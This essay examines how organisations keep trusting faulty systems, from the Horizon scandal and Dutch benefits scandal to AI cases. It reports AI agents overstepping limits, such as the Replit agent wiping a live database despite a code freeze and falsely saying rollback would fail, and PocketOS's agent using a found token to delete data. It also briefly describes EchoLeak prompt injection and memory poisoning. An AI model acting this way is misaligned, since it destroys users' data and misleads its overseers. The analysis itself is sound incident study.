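Repetition alone makes a claim feel truer. In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the statements repeated each time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others did not rise. The effect is small, but people in an office repeat claims about their systems far more than three times.

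Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already thinks and to judge other evidence more harshly. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students who firmly supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted. The researchers had varied which method was paired with which result, so the quality of the methods could not explain this. A manager who receives a complaint about a system he trusts is in a similar position, except that he also decides what evidence the organisation collects next.

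Handling complaints one at a time hides any pattern in them. Suppose a chain has 12,000 branches, each balances its accounts monthly, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000. An average branch would have a false shortfall about once in 830 years, so an adviser who takes a single call has good reason to suspect the caller. But the whole chain would have about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 29, the software would have caused about a third of all the shortfalls, and the chain could discover this only by comparing cases.

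Each decision based on the system makes a fault harder to admit. A company that has dismissed ten people on the strength of its figures can't accept the eleventh person's explanation without reopening ten cases, and the managers who approved those dismissals may be the ones who decide whether to do so. The ten cases also look like evidence that the figures are right, especially if some of the ten paid to avoid a dispute. Eventually the person harmed has to prove that the system failed, usually without access to its records.

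The experiments behind the first two explanations involved individuals and lasted minutes or weeks. The best evidence of what happens inside an organisation over twenty years comes from courts and inquiries.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained the software, which did not use AI. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. In England and Wales it could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, so the organisation that had bought the software and wanted the money also decided whom to prosecute.

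Fujitsu's engineers knew of faults that could create false shortfalls. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, Scotland, sometimes stopped counters within a branch from sharing records, so staff could unknowingly enter one transfer of cash twice. In February 2006 an engineer wrote in Fujitsu's log that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Subpostmasters could not see that log. Many later testified that helpline staff at the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble.

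After *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, the Post Office's managing director asked a senior finance manager, Rod Ismay, to set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon. In his August 2010 report, Ismay gave those reasons and argued against an independent review, warning that "any perception that POL [Post Office Limited] doubts its own systems" would halt all criminal prosecutions.

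That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss another bug, which had affected about 60 branches. Their note listed the risk that news of the bug would give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In October, a jury tried Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey whom the Post Office accused of stealing about £74,600. The prosecution told the jury about Callendar Square but not about the newer bug, and argued that she would have noticed any real computer problem. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

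Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. In an interim report in July 2013, they described two bugs that had affected 76 branches and said they had so far found no system-wide problem. The Post Office's public response emphasised the second finding. A week after the report, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, its expert witness against Misra, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people it had convicted until 2020.

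The belief ended when outsiders combined the complaints and obtained the records. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a High Court action against the Post Office. In March 2019, after losing the first main judgment, the Post Office asked the judge to stand down for apparent bias, and he refused. In December he ruled that bugs had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and he compared the Post Office's defence of the original system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He had examined Fujitsu's error logs, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing.

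In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Most of the rest stood until a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry in January 2024, and Parliament quashed them by statute that May. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions at more than 900, and the public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams puts it at about 1,000. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had died by suicide because of their treatment. Many more subpostmasters repaid money they did not owe. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair put total redress at over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people.

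### What carries over to AI

The Horizon case doesn't show how often, or in what ways, AI systems err. The Callendar Square error came from a software bug that engineers could trace and eventually fix. When a language model leaves the hot-water interval out of a summary, there may be no bug to find, and the same request may produce a correct summary the next day. Someone harmed by the first summary could then have trouble showing that the error happened, unless the organisation had saved that summary.

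People also know that AI makes mistakes, whereas few juries in 2010 would have assumed that an accounting system did. That should make it harder to insist that an AI system can't be wrong. But an organisation could still defend the system by pointing to its human reviewers, as Green warned, or dismiss a complaint because it concerned last year's model.

The Post Office kept believing in Horizon because the system was usually right, complaints about it came in one at a time, the people harmed could not see its records, and the Post Office had already punished people based on its figures. These conditions had little to do with how Horizon worked, and a benefits agency or an insurer that uses AI could easily meet all four.

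### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the Post Office's belief easier to defend. From the 1980s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone typing in wrong data. Prosecutors used much the same argument against Misra, and Callendar Square disproves it. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

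Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes. Most of the evidence subpostmasters needed was in Fujitsu's logs. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving defendants to show otherwise.

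It is disputed whether a different rule would have saved the Horizon defendants. The technology news site DIGIT reports the government's view that the miscarriages came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 was a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills, and a Fujitsu engineer could have vouched for Horizon in the same way. But under the presumption, the Post Office did not even have to ask whether Horizon had worked properly at a given branch until a defendant found grounds for doubt. A rule that gave defendants the error logs would probably have helped them more than one that required a signed assurance.

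Successive governments have resisted reform mainly because nearly every criminal case now involves a computer. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records two ministers, from different parties, warning in very similar terms of delays and extra work for prosecutors. Peers debated an amendment in March 2026 that was meant to address this objection. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that the sponsor withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to pursue changes to court rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, said that courts in France, Germany and India "have not ground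 to a halt" despite the stricter requirements that the minister's own research had found there.

The committee that writes those rules discussed a draft on 1 May. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved a narrower change, to help courts apply existing law on documents and on machine output that depends on information people supplied, and sent it to ministers to discuss with the peers. The next amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), came into force on 5 October without that change. The presumption that helped to convict Misra therefore remained in force after the latest attempt to abolish it.

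The presumption suits AI even less than it suited Horizon. A language model may be working as its makers expect when it invents a court case, so proof that it worked would not prove that its output was true. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the law should distinguish systems that follow fixed rules from those that produce probabilities. The matter is also unsettled in the United States, where the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put off its proposed rule on machine-generated evidence in May 2026 for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

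### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A risk-scoring model contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although law and policy did more damage. Frimpong (2026) recounts in *AI Debris* that the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to flag benefit applications as possibly fraudulent, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and ruled this discriminatory.

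The score affected which families officials examined, but how much a family had to repay depended on the tax authority's reading of the law. The authority read the law as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court supported that reading until 2019. If a family had received €10,000 in a year but could not show that it had paid the last €500 of its own share of the childcare fees, it might have to repay all of it. Officials also refused instalment plans to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Some cases did not start with a score. In 2014, the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families because its investigators suspected the childminding agency those families used.

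If the model had been fair but the rule had stayed the same, the authority would still have ruined families, though a different mix of them. Reclaiming only what each family owed would have made most of the debts far smaller, although with the same model the authority would still have discriminated in its checks.

According to Frimpong, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Youth protection services removed children from affected families in more than 1,600 cases. That number includes any removals that would have happened anyway, so it does not show how many the debts caused.

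In this case, the organisation's beliefs were mostly about the parents and the law. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

### Belief or concealment

Alternatively, officials may never have believed Horizon was robust and may have hidden the truth. Their public statements can't show which is true, because they would have called Horizon robust either way. Private documents are better evidence, provided the writers did not expect outsiders to read them.

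Some of the Post Office's documents suggest concealment. The staff who worried in 2010 about giving branches "ammunition" knew that there was a bug, and whoever decided to withhold Clarke's advice knew its contents. Other documents look more like evidence of sincere belief in Horizon. The lawyer who mocked the "bandwagon" was writing to colleagues and had no need to deceive them about his opinion of the system.

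In January 2015, Paula Vennells, the chief executive, was preparing to appear before a committee of MPs and emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could get into branch accounts remotely. She asked for the true answer, but added, "I need to say no it is not possible". If she had known that remote access was possible, she would have had little reason to ask, unless she wanted a record of having asked. But she was not asking with an open mind, since she specified the answer she needed.

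The Post Office's conduct in court is harder to interpret. If its directors knew what Fujitsu's logs contained, they had a strong reason to settle before a judge saw them. Instead, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Lord Beamish in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament. The directors may have believed the system was reliable, or they may have hoped the claimants would run out of money first.

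The most likely explanation is that some people knew about Horizon's faults and others believed what those people told them. Engineers and lawyers learned of particular faults, while senior managers received assurances without the evidence behind them. This is uncertainty absorption by people who had a motive to leave the evidence out. Some managers also avoided questions that might have had unwelcome answers. The inquiry's first volume is consistent with this explanation. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, it concluded that a "number of senior" people were aware of the faults, although the volume mainly concerns human impact and redress. The findings on what executives knew, and when, are due in a later part of the report. In June 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September as the earliest possible date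 for that part and described even September as unlikely.

Sincere belief in a system and deliberate concealment of its faults need different checks. Contrary evidence may change the mind of a manager who sincerely believes in the system, but it won't help when officials already have that evidence and are hiding it, as some Robodebt officials did. In that case, an outsider needs the power to demand documents. The chief constable whose force produced the football intelligence report denied that the force had used AI, which raises the question of whether he believed this or was concealing the truth.

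### After the system has gone

A system's results continue to affect an organisation after the system is withdrawn, and Frimpong gives several reasons. Staff may keep using its categories as informal good practice, its scores stay in the records, and other work has come to depend on them. People who acted on its output have a reason to keep justifying what they did, and those who could once do the work without it may have lost the skill.

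The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, as Frimpong acknowledges. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations, but nobody outside the company has documented whether those recommendations influenced their later decisions. The aftermath of the Dutch case is documented, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

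Horizon's effects have lasted even longer. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support and was still reviewing those cases in July 2026. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the compensation process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

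The Post Office may still tend to assume that its software is right. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims. Yet when the first Capture conviction reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, the Post Office opposed the appeal, although the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong". The Post Office may have had a legal reason particular to that case, but it can't have been relying on Horizon's reputation.

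Correcting old results is especially hard if nobody recorded where they came from. Frimpong proposes that an organisation preserve a list of the decisions a system influenced before shutting the system down, which is sensible but untested. The pump factory has no such list. If it banned AI summaries the day after the seal burst, the figure of 4,000 would still be in the sister factory's schedule, the spare-parts forecast and the budget, and none of those documents mentions AI.

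## When an AI output leads to action with little or no human review

If the pump factory had let its AI system write directly to the maintenance schedule, the system could have missed the hot-water interval in the manual and set 4,000 hours for every pump in the building within a minute. The figure would have entered the schedule without a planner typing it or the head of engineering signing it.

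When software acts by itself, people approve its actions in advance by deciding what it may change, what score triggers an action, or which items are on the list it works through. A manager who grants write access in effect approves every change the system will make, without seeing any of them. Michigan's benefits agency did much the same when it let its MiDAS system issue a finding of fraud because a questionnaire went unanswered. An agent that edits a database also creates the formal record and takes the action in one step.

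A person who has only seconds to object is in a similar position. The Patriot crews had about a minute, so the outcome depended heavily on classification rules and training that others had decided on long before.

### Less time and more damage

Suppose a clerk who updates 40 records in an eight-hour day misreads a rule. If a colleague notices after two hours, ten records are wrong. An AI agent that misreads the same rule and updates 40 records a minute will have changed 4,800 by then. Somebody would have to notice within 15 seconds to limit the damage to ten records. A better model will misread rules less often, but each misreading will still spread just as fast.

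Errors also become harder to reverse. An agent can delete a database in seconds, but restoring it requires a copy that the agent couldn't reach, and someone has to work out what changed after that copy was made. Other people may already have acted on the incorrect records. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as launching a missile or sending an email that the recipient has already read.

Acting without review is sometimes the right choice. A bank that freezes a card after a suspicious payment may annoy an honest customer, but waiting for an employee would let a thief keep spending. The customer will notice a mistaken freeze at once, and the bank can lift it with one phone call. Deleting data without review lacks these advantages, because waiting for approval rarely does harm, and a mistaken deletion can go unnoticed and be hard to reverse.

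Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's. The restrictions have to be enforced by software that the agent can't override. In the following cases, the agents had more access than their tasks needed.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

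Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Nothing in the software enforced it, and the agent could write to the live database throughout. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as one of several in which agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments failed in use.

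Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which the *Financial Times* reported the following February. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their spending, and the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. Amazon publicly attributed the outage to user error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the outage affected one service in one region. After the outage, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

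Amazon is partly right, since a person with the same access could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, so permissions that are safe for engineers may not be safe for an agent. Requiring an agent to ask for authorisation is not a complete solution. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to obtain, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

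A deletion in April 2026 was more serious because it also destroyed the backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. The agent searched other files and found an access token created for managing web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete data that PocketOS kept with its hosting company, Railway. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

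Railway kept its routine backups in the same storage volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too, and Crane's most recent separate copy was three months old. Customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway's chief executive later said the company had restored the data from its own disaster backups and changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay. The delay gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion, though it does not make the agent less likely to attempt one.

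These cases became public because a customer complained online or someone spoke to a newspaper. A company that restores its database has little reason to tell anyone about the loss, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data. In these cases, the size of the loss depended at least as much on the backups as on the agent.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

People copied the pump factory's wrong interval into the spare-parts forecast and the budget, but agents with access to the same files could make the same copies within minutes. Agents also often can't distinguish checked facts from guesses in another agent's output, because hedges are among the first details lost in a handoff, as happened in the relay experiment with Gemini.

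Pan and colleagues summarise two 2026 experiments on larger groups of agents. One studied hierarchies in which a lead agent delegates work to others, which may delegate it further. In some of these hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more of their tasks. A manager who tracked only completed tasks would think the system was improving. One possible explanation is that agents drop limits such as "do not touch the live database" when they shorten their instructions, but the summary does not establish this.

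The other experiment found that agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. An agent that checks the work of another agent built on the same model may therefore miss the errors the other makes.

A theoretical result that Pan and colleagues cite helps explain when a second agent is useful. If no agent in a chain brings in new information, the chain can't do better than a single ideal decision-maker with all the information the agents had. A second agent can therefore discover the interval missing from the pump summary by opening the manual, but not by rereading the summary.

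Errors can also persist within one agent. Some agents keep notes between tasks and act on them later. Researchers have shown that attackers can plant false entries in these notes to steer what the agent does. An ordinary mistake in the notes would presumably have the same effect for as long as it stayed there.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. An Iranian prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, down from the 168 reported earlier.

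The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran was responsible for the attack. By June, according to Airwars, the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American missiles had hit the school, that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

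Whether AI contributed is much less certain. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account comes from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed officials and have changed over time. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reportedly labelled the school a target and passed that information to Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people reviewing the site with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

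In September, Bloomberg published a fuller investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Torpey (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Yet commercial satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

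One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and wrote remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. On this account, the people who built the strike package never received the remarks and so could not have ignored them, although press summaries often list "ignored warnings" among the causes.

The Maven Smart System, an AI platform built by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. A Pentagon official said Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

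According to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm at the Pentagon or Centcom reviewed the site before the strike.

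The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and prepare in advance. But hitting more targets is likely to produce more errors even if each target is reviewed just as carefully. If one record in 200 were out of date (an invented rate), a list of 50 targets would probably contain no outdated records, while a list of 1,000 would contain about five.

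Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had broken a promise to provide one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

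Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing targets. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had since replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

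The investigators sent their findings to Centcom in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In May the head of Centcom said the investigation was coming to an end. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November.

Outdated intelligence is the cause best supported by the available evidence, because it recurs in press accounts and the satellite images are public. It can also cause such a strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

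The case against Maven is weaker. A slower process might have compared old and new images of the school, or it might only have had more people approve the same wrong record. No published evidence shows which would have happened. There is also no evidence that Maven acted alone. Bloomberg described it as informing human decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

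The AI's own error is much clearer in another military case from 2026. Torpey describes an analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. The claim did not come from a stale record, so better databases alone would not have prevented the error.

### Which records an investigator needs

After the Replit deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true. An investigator needs records made while the agent was working.

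*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for using such records, based partly on methods for investigating human error in aviation. The framework divides possible causes into three groups. System factors are present every time the agent runs, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an ambiguous request, excessive access or a web page containing false information. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

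An incident often has causes in more than one group. The table applies the framework's main kinds of record to a deletion like Replit's.

| Record | What it contains | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log of the model | Prompts, material the model read, its written reasoning, and its actions with times | Whether the instruction to change nothing was still in front of the model when it deleted the data |
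| Logs of the surrounding software | What filters and other components received and returned | Whether a confirmation step ran, failed or did not exist |
| System documents and change logs | Exact model version, settings and recent updates | Whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour, and how to reproduce the failure |
| Tool records | Credentials, permitted actions, errors, and the state of the data before and after | How the agent got access to the live database, and what it destroyed |

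The EchoLeak vulnerability, which researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025, shows why public information is seldom enough to explain an AI failure. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults may need different remedies. The model's reasoning log might have helped show which one occurred, though not conclusively, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

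Companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. The seal in the pump factory burst after 2,300 running hours, or at least 96 days, so under a 30-day limit the log of the faulty summary would have been deleted two months or more before the failure. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where agents handle riskier work, though this costs money and means storing more private data.

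The framework is a proposal, and its three groups centre on the agent. The aviation scheme it draws on also has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, and an investigator of a case like Minab would need evidence about both. Useful records would include the date anyone last verified the site's military label, whether Maven displayed that date, how long each reviewer had the file open, and what Centcom had told its staff about the checks Maven performed.

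## One case from start to finish: West Midlands Police and the football ban

In October 2025 a panel in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, and some of the force's evidence was false information from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Inspectors and MPs have since documented most of the steps, so the case is useful for examining how much an AI error contributed to an organisation's actions.

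The panel was a safety advisory group, a forum in which the council, the police, the club and others discuss the safety of an event. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander planned the tactics, and bronze commanders ran parts of the operation. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) presented the police inspectorate's preliminary findings in January, and MPs published their findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) in February. Some important dates come from a letter to the MPs from Craig Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time.

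| Date | Event | Stage | Check that could have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Copilot gives an intelligence manager a match that never took place, and the silver commander notes it in his plan | Output failure, formalisation | Looking up the match |
| 1 October | A chief inspector talks to Dutch police about earlier violence | None (no AI involved) | Recording the call, or asking the Dutch to confirm the notes |
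| 7 October | Police brief the safety group for the first time | Approval begins | Questions from the group |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale | Approval | The request itself, if it had asked for sources |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from Copilot | Formalisation | Comparing the reply with official Dutch reports |
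| 16 October | The group decides on the ban | Approval, reliance | Firm challenge from the group |
| 24 October | The group considers a written report that includes the invented match | Formalisation, approval | Review by the force's intelligence unit |
| 1 December and 6 January 2026 | The chief constable denies to MPs that the match came from AI | Institutional belief | Tracing the match back to the original search |
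| 12 January | He admits that it did | Correction | The outside inspection, which brought the facts to light |

### How the case for a ban grew

On 5 September an intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. Copilot gave a match against West Ham United that never happened. According to Guildford, the silver commander received this result by email the same day and noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager then presented it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. By then the match was part of an operational plan, and officers at the meeting had little reason to ask where the information came from.

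The last real match was against Chelsea. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in evidence that he had attended it along with about 3,000 Maccabi fans. A call to the Metropolitan Police, who cover both London clubs, would have exposed the invented match and might have produced a report on the real one. When an MP asked Guildford why nobody had called, he said he believed it was because the information was irrelevant.

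At this stage the force still planned to admit both sets of fans, although it had good reasons to worry. A visit by Legia Warsaw in 2023 had led to serious disorder and 50 arrests. Early in September, police had received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including calls for people to "arm themselves" before the match. Cooke and the MPs both accepted that the match was high-risk.

The force changed its plan after the video call on 1 October. A chief inspector spoke to the three Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious violence in the city. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander that night and the gold commander the next day. He typed the notes into an email on 9 October and disposed of the originals. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*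 (2026), he explained that he had wanted honesty and candour from fellow professionals.

An informal call is a reasonable way to get candour, but it left the commanders with one man's account and no way to check it. This was uncertainty absorption without any AI. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the chief inspector had understood it. Cooke also noted that the force apparently consulted no police outside the Netherlands, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries. Lord Mann counted 103 away matches in Europe, so someone could have requested police reports on the other 102.

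The first briefing to the safety group, on 7 October, was largely accurate. Cooke found one discrepancy, in the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. MPs later took a line in the minutes about an "absence of intelligence" to mean that the police had recommended a ban with no intelligence to support it. But Guildford said the silver commander had been explaining why he had no concerns about Aston Villa's own fans.

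Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans, because the proposal had met with some challenge. In a letter dated 10 October, the gold commander replied that the disorder in Amsterdam was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and said that people had been thrown into the river. The Home Affairs Committee found that some information in the letter came from an AI search. Copilot's output had therefore reached the chair before the decision, although the invented match had not.

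The chair was right to ask for a clearer rationale, but the request may have made matters worse. People asked for a rationale rather than for sources are likely to give a more forceful argument instead of evidence to examine, especially if they have already made up their minds.

On 16 October the police briefed the group again, without the letter's false claims, and the group decided that Maccabi should have no tickets. MPs criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. They also pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. But Cooke found that an unusually large number of senior officers had attended, and that the force had argued so strongly that members had little or no choice but to agree. The group also included councillors who had campaigned against the match. The MPs could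 not determine whether political pressure had caused the decision.

### The written report

The ban drew immediate criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. Its chair asked the police to set out in writing the information behind their assessment. The silver commander prepared the report, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force had apparently approved it. The report wrongly gave the West Ham match as Maccabi's most recent in the UK. Cooke listed seven other errors in it, all about Amsterdam.

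| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The claim combined several sources and wrongly presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
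| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | A group, apparently pro-Palestinian, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

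The force already had the evidence to correct some of these errors. It had assessed the official Dutch reports, which confirm that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. Cooke also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the bronze commander for intelligence was not involved in preparing the report. As a result, the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

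The intelligence unit might still have missed the invented match. An intelligence manager had found it and briefed senior officers on it five weeks earlier, so a reviewer could easily have recognised it and let it through. To catch it, someone would have had to open a source for every statement, including the familiar ones.

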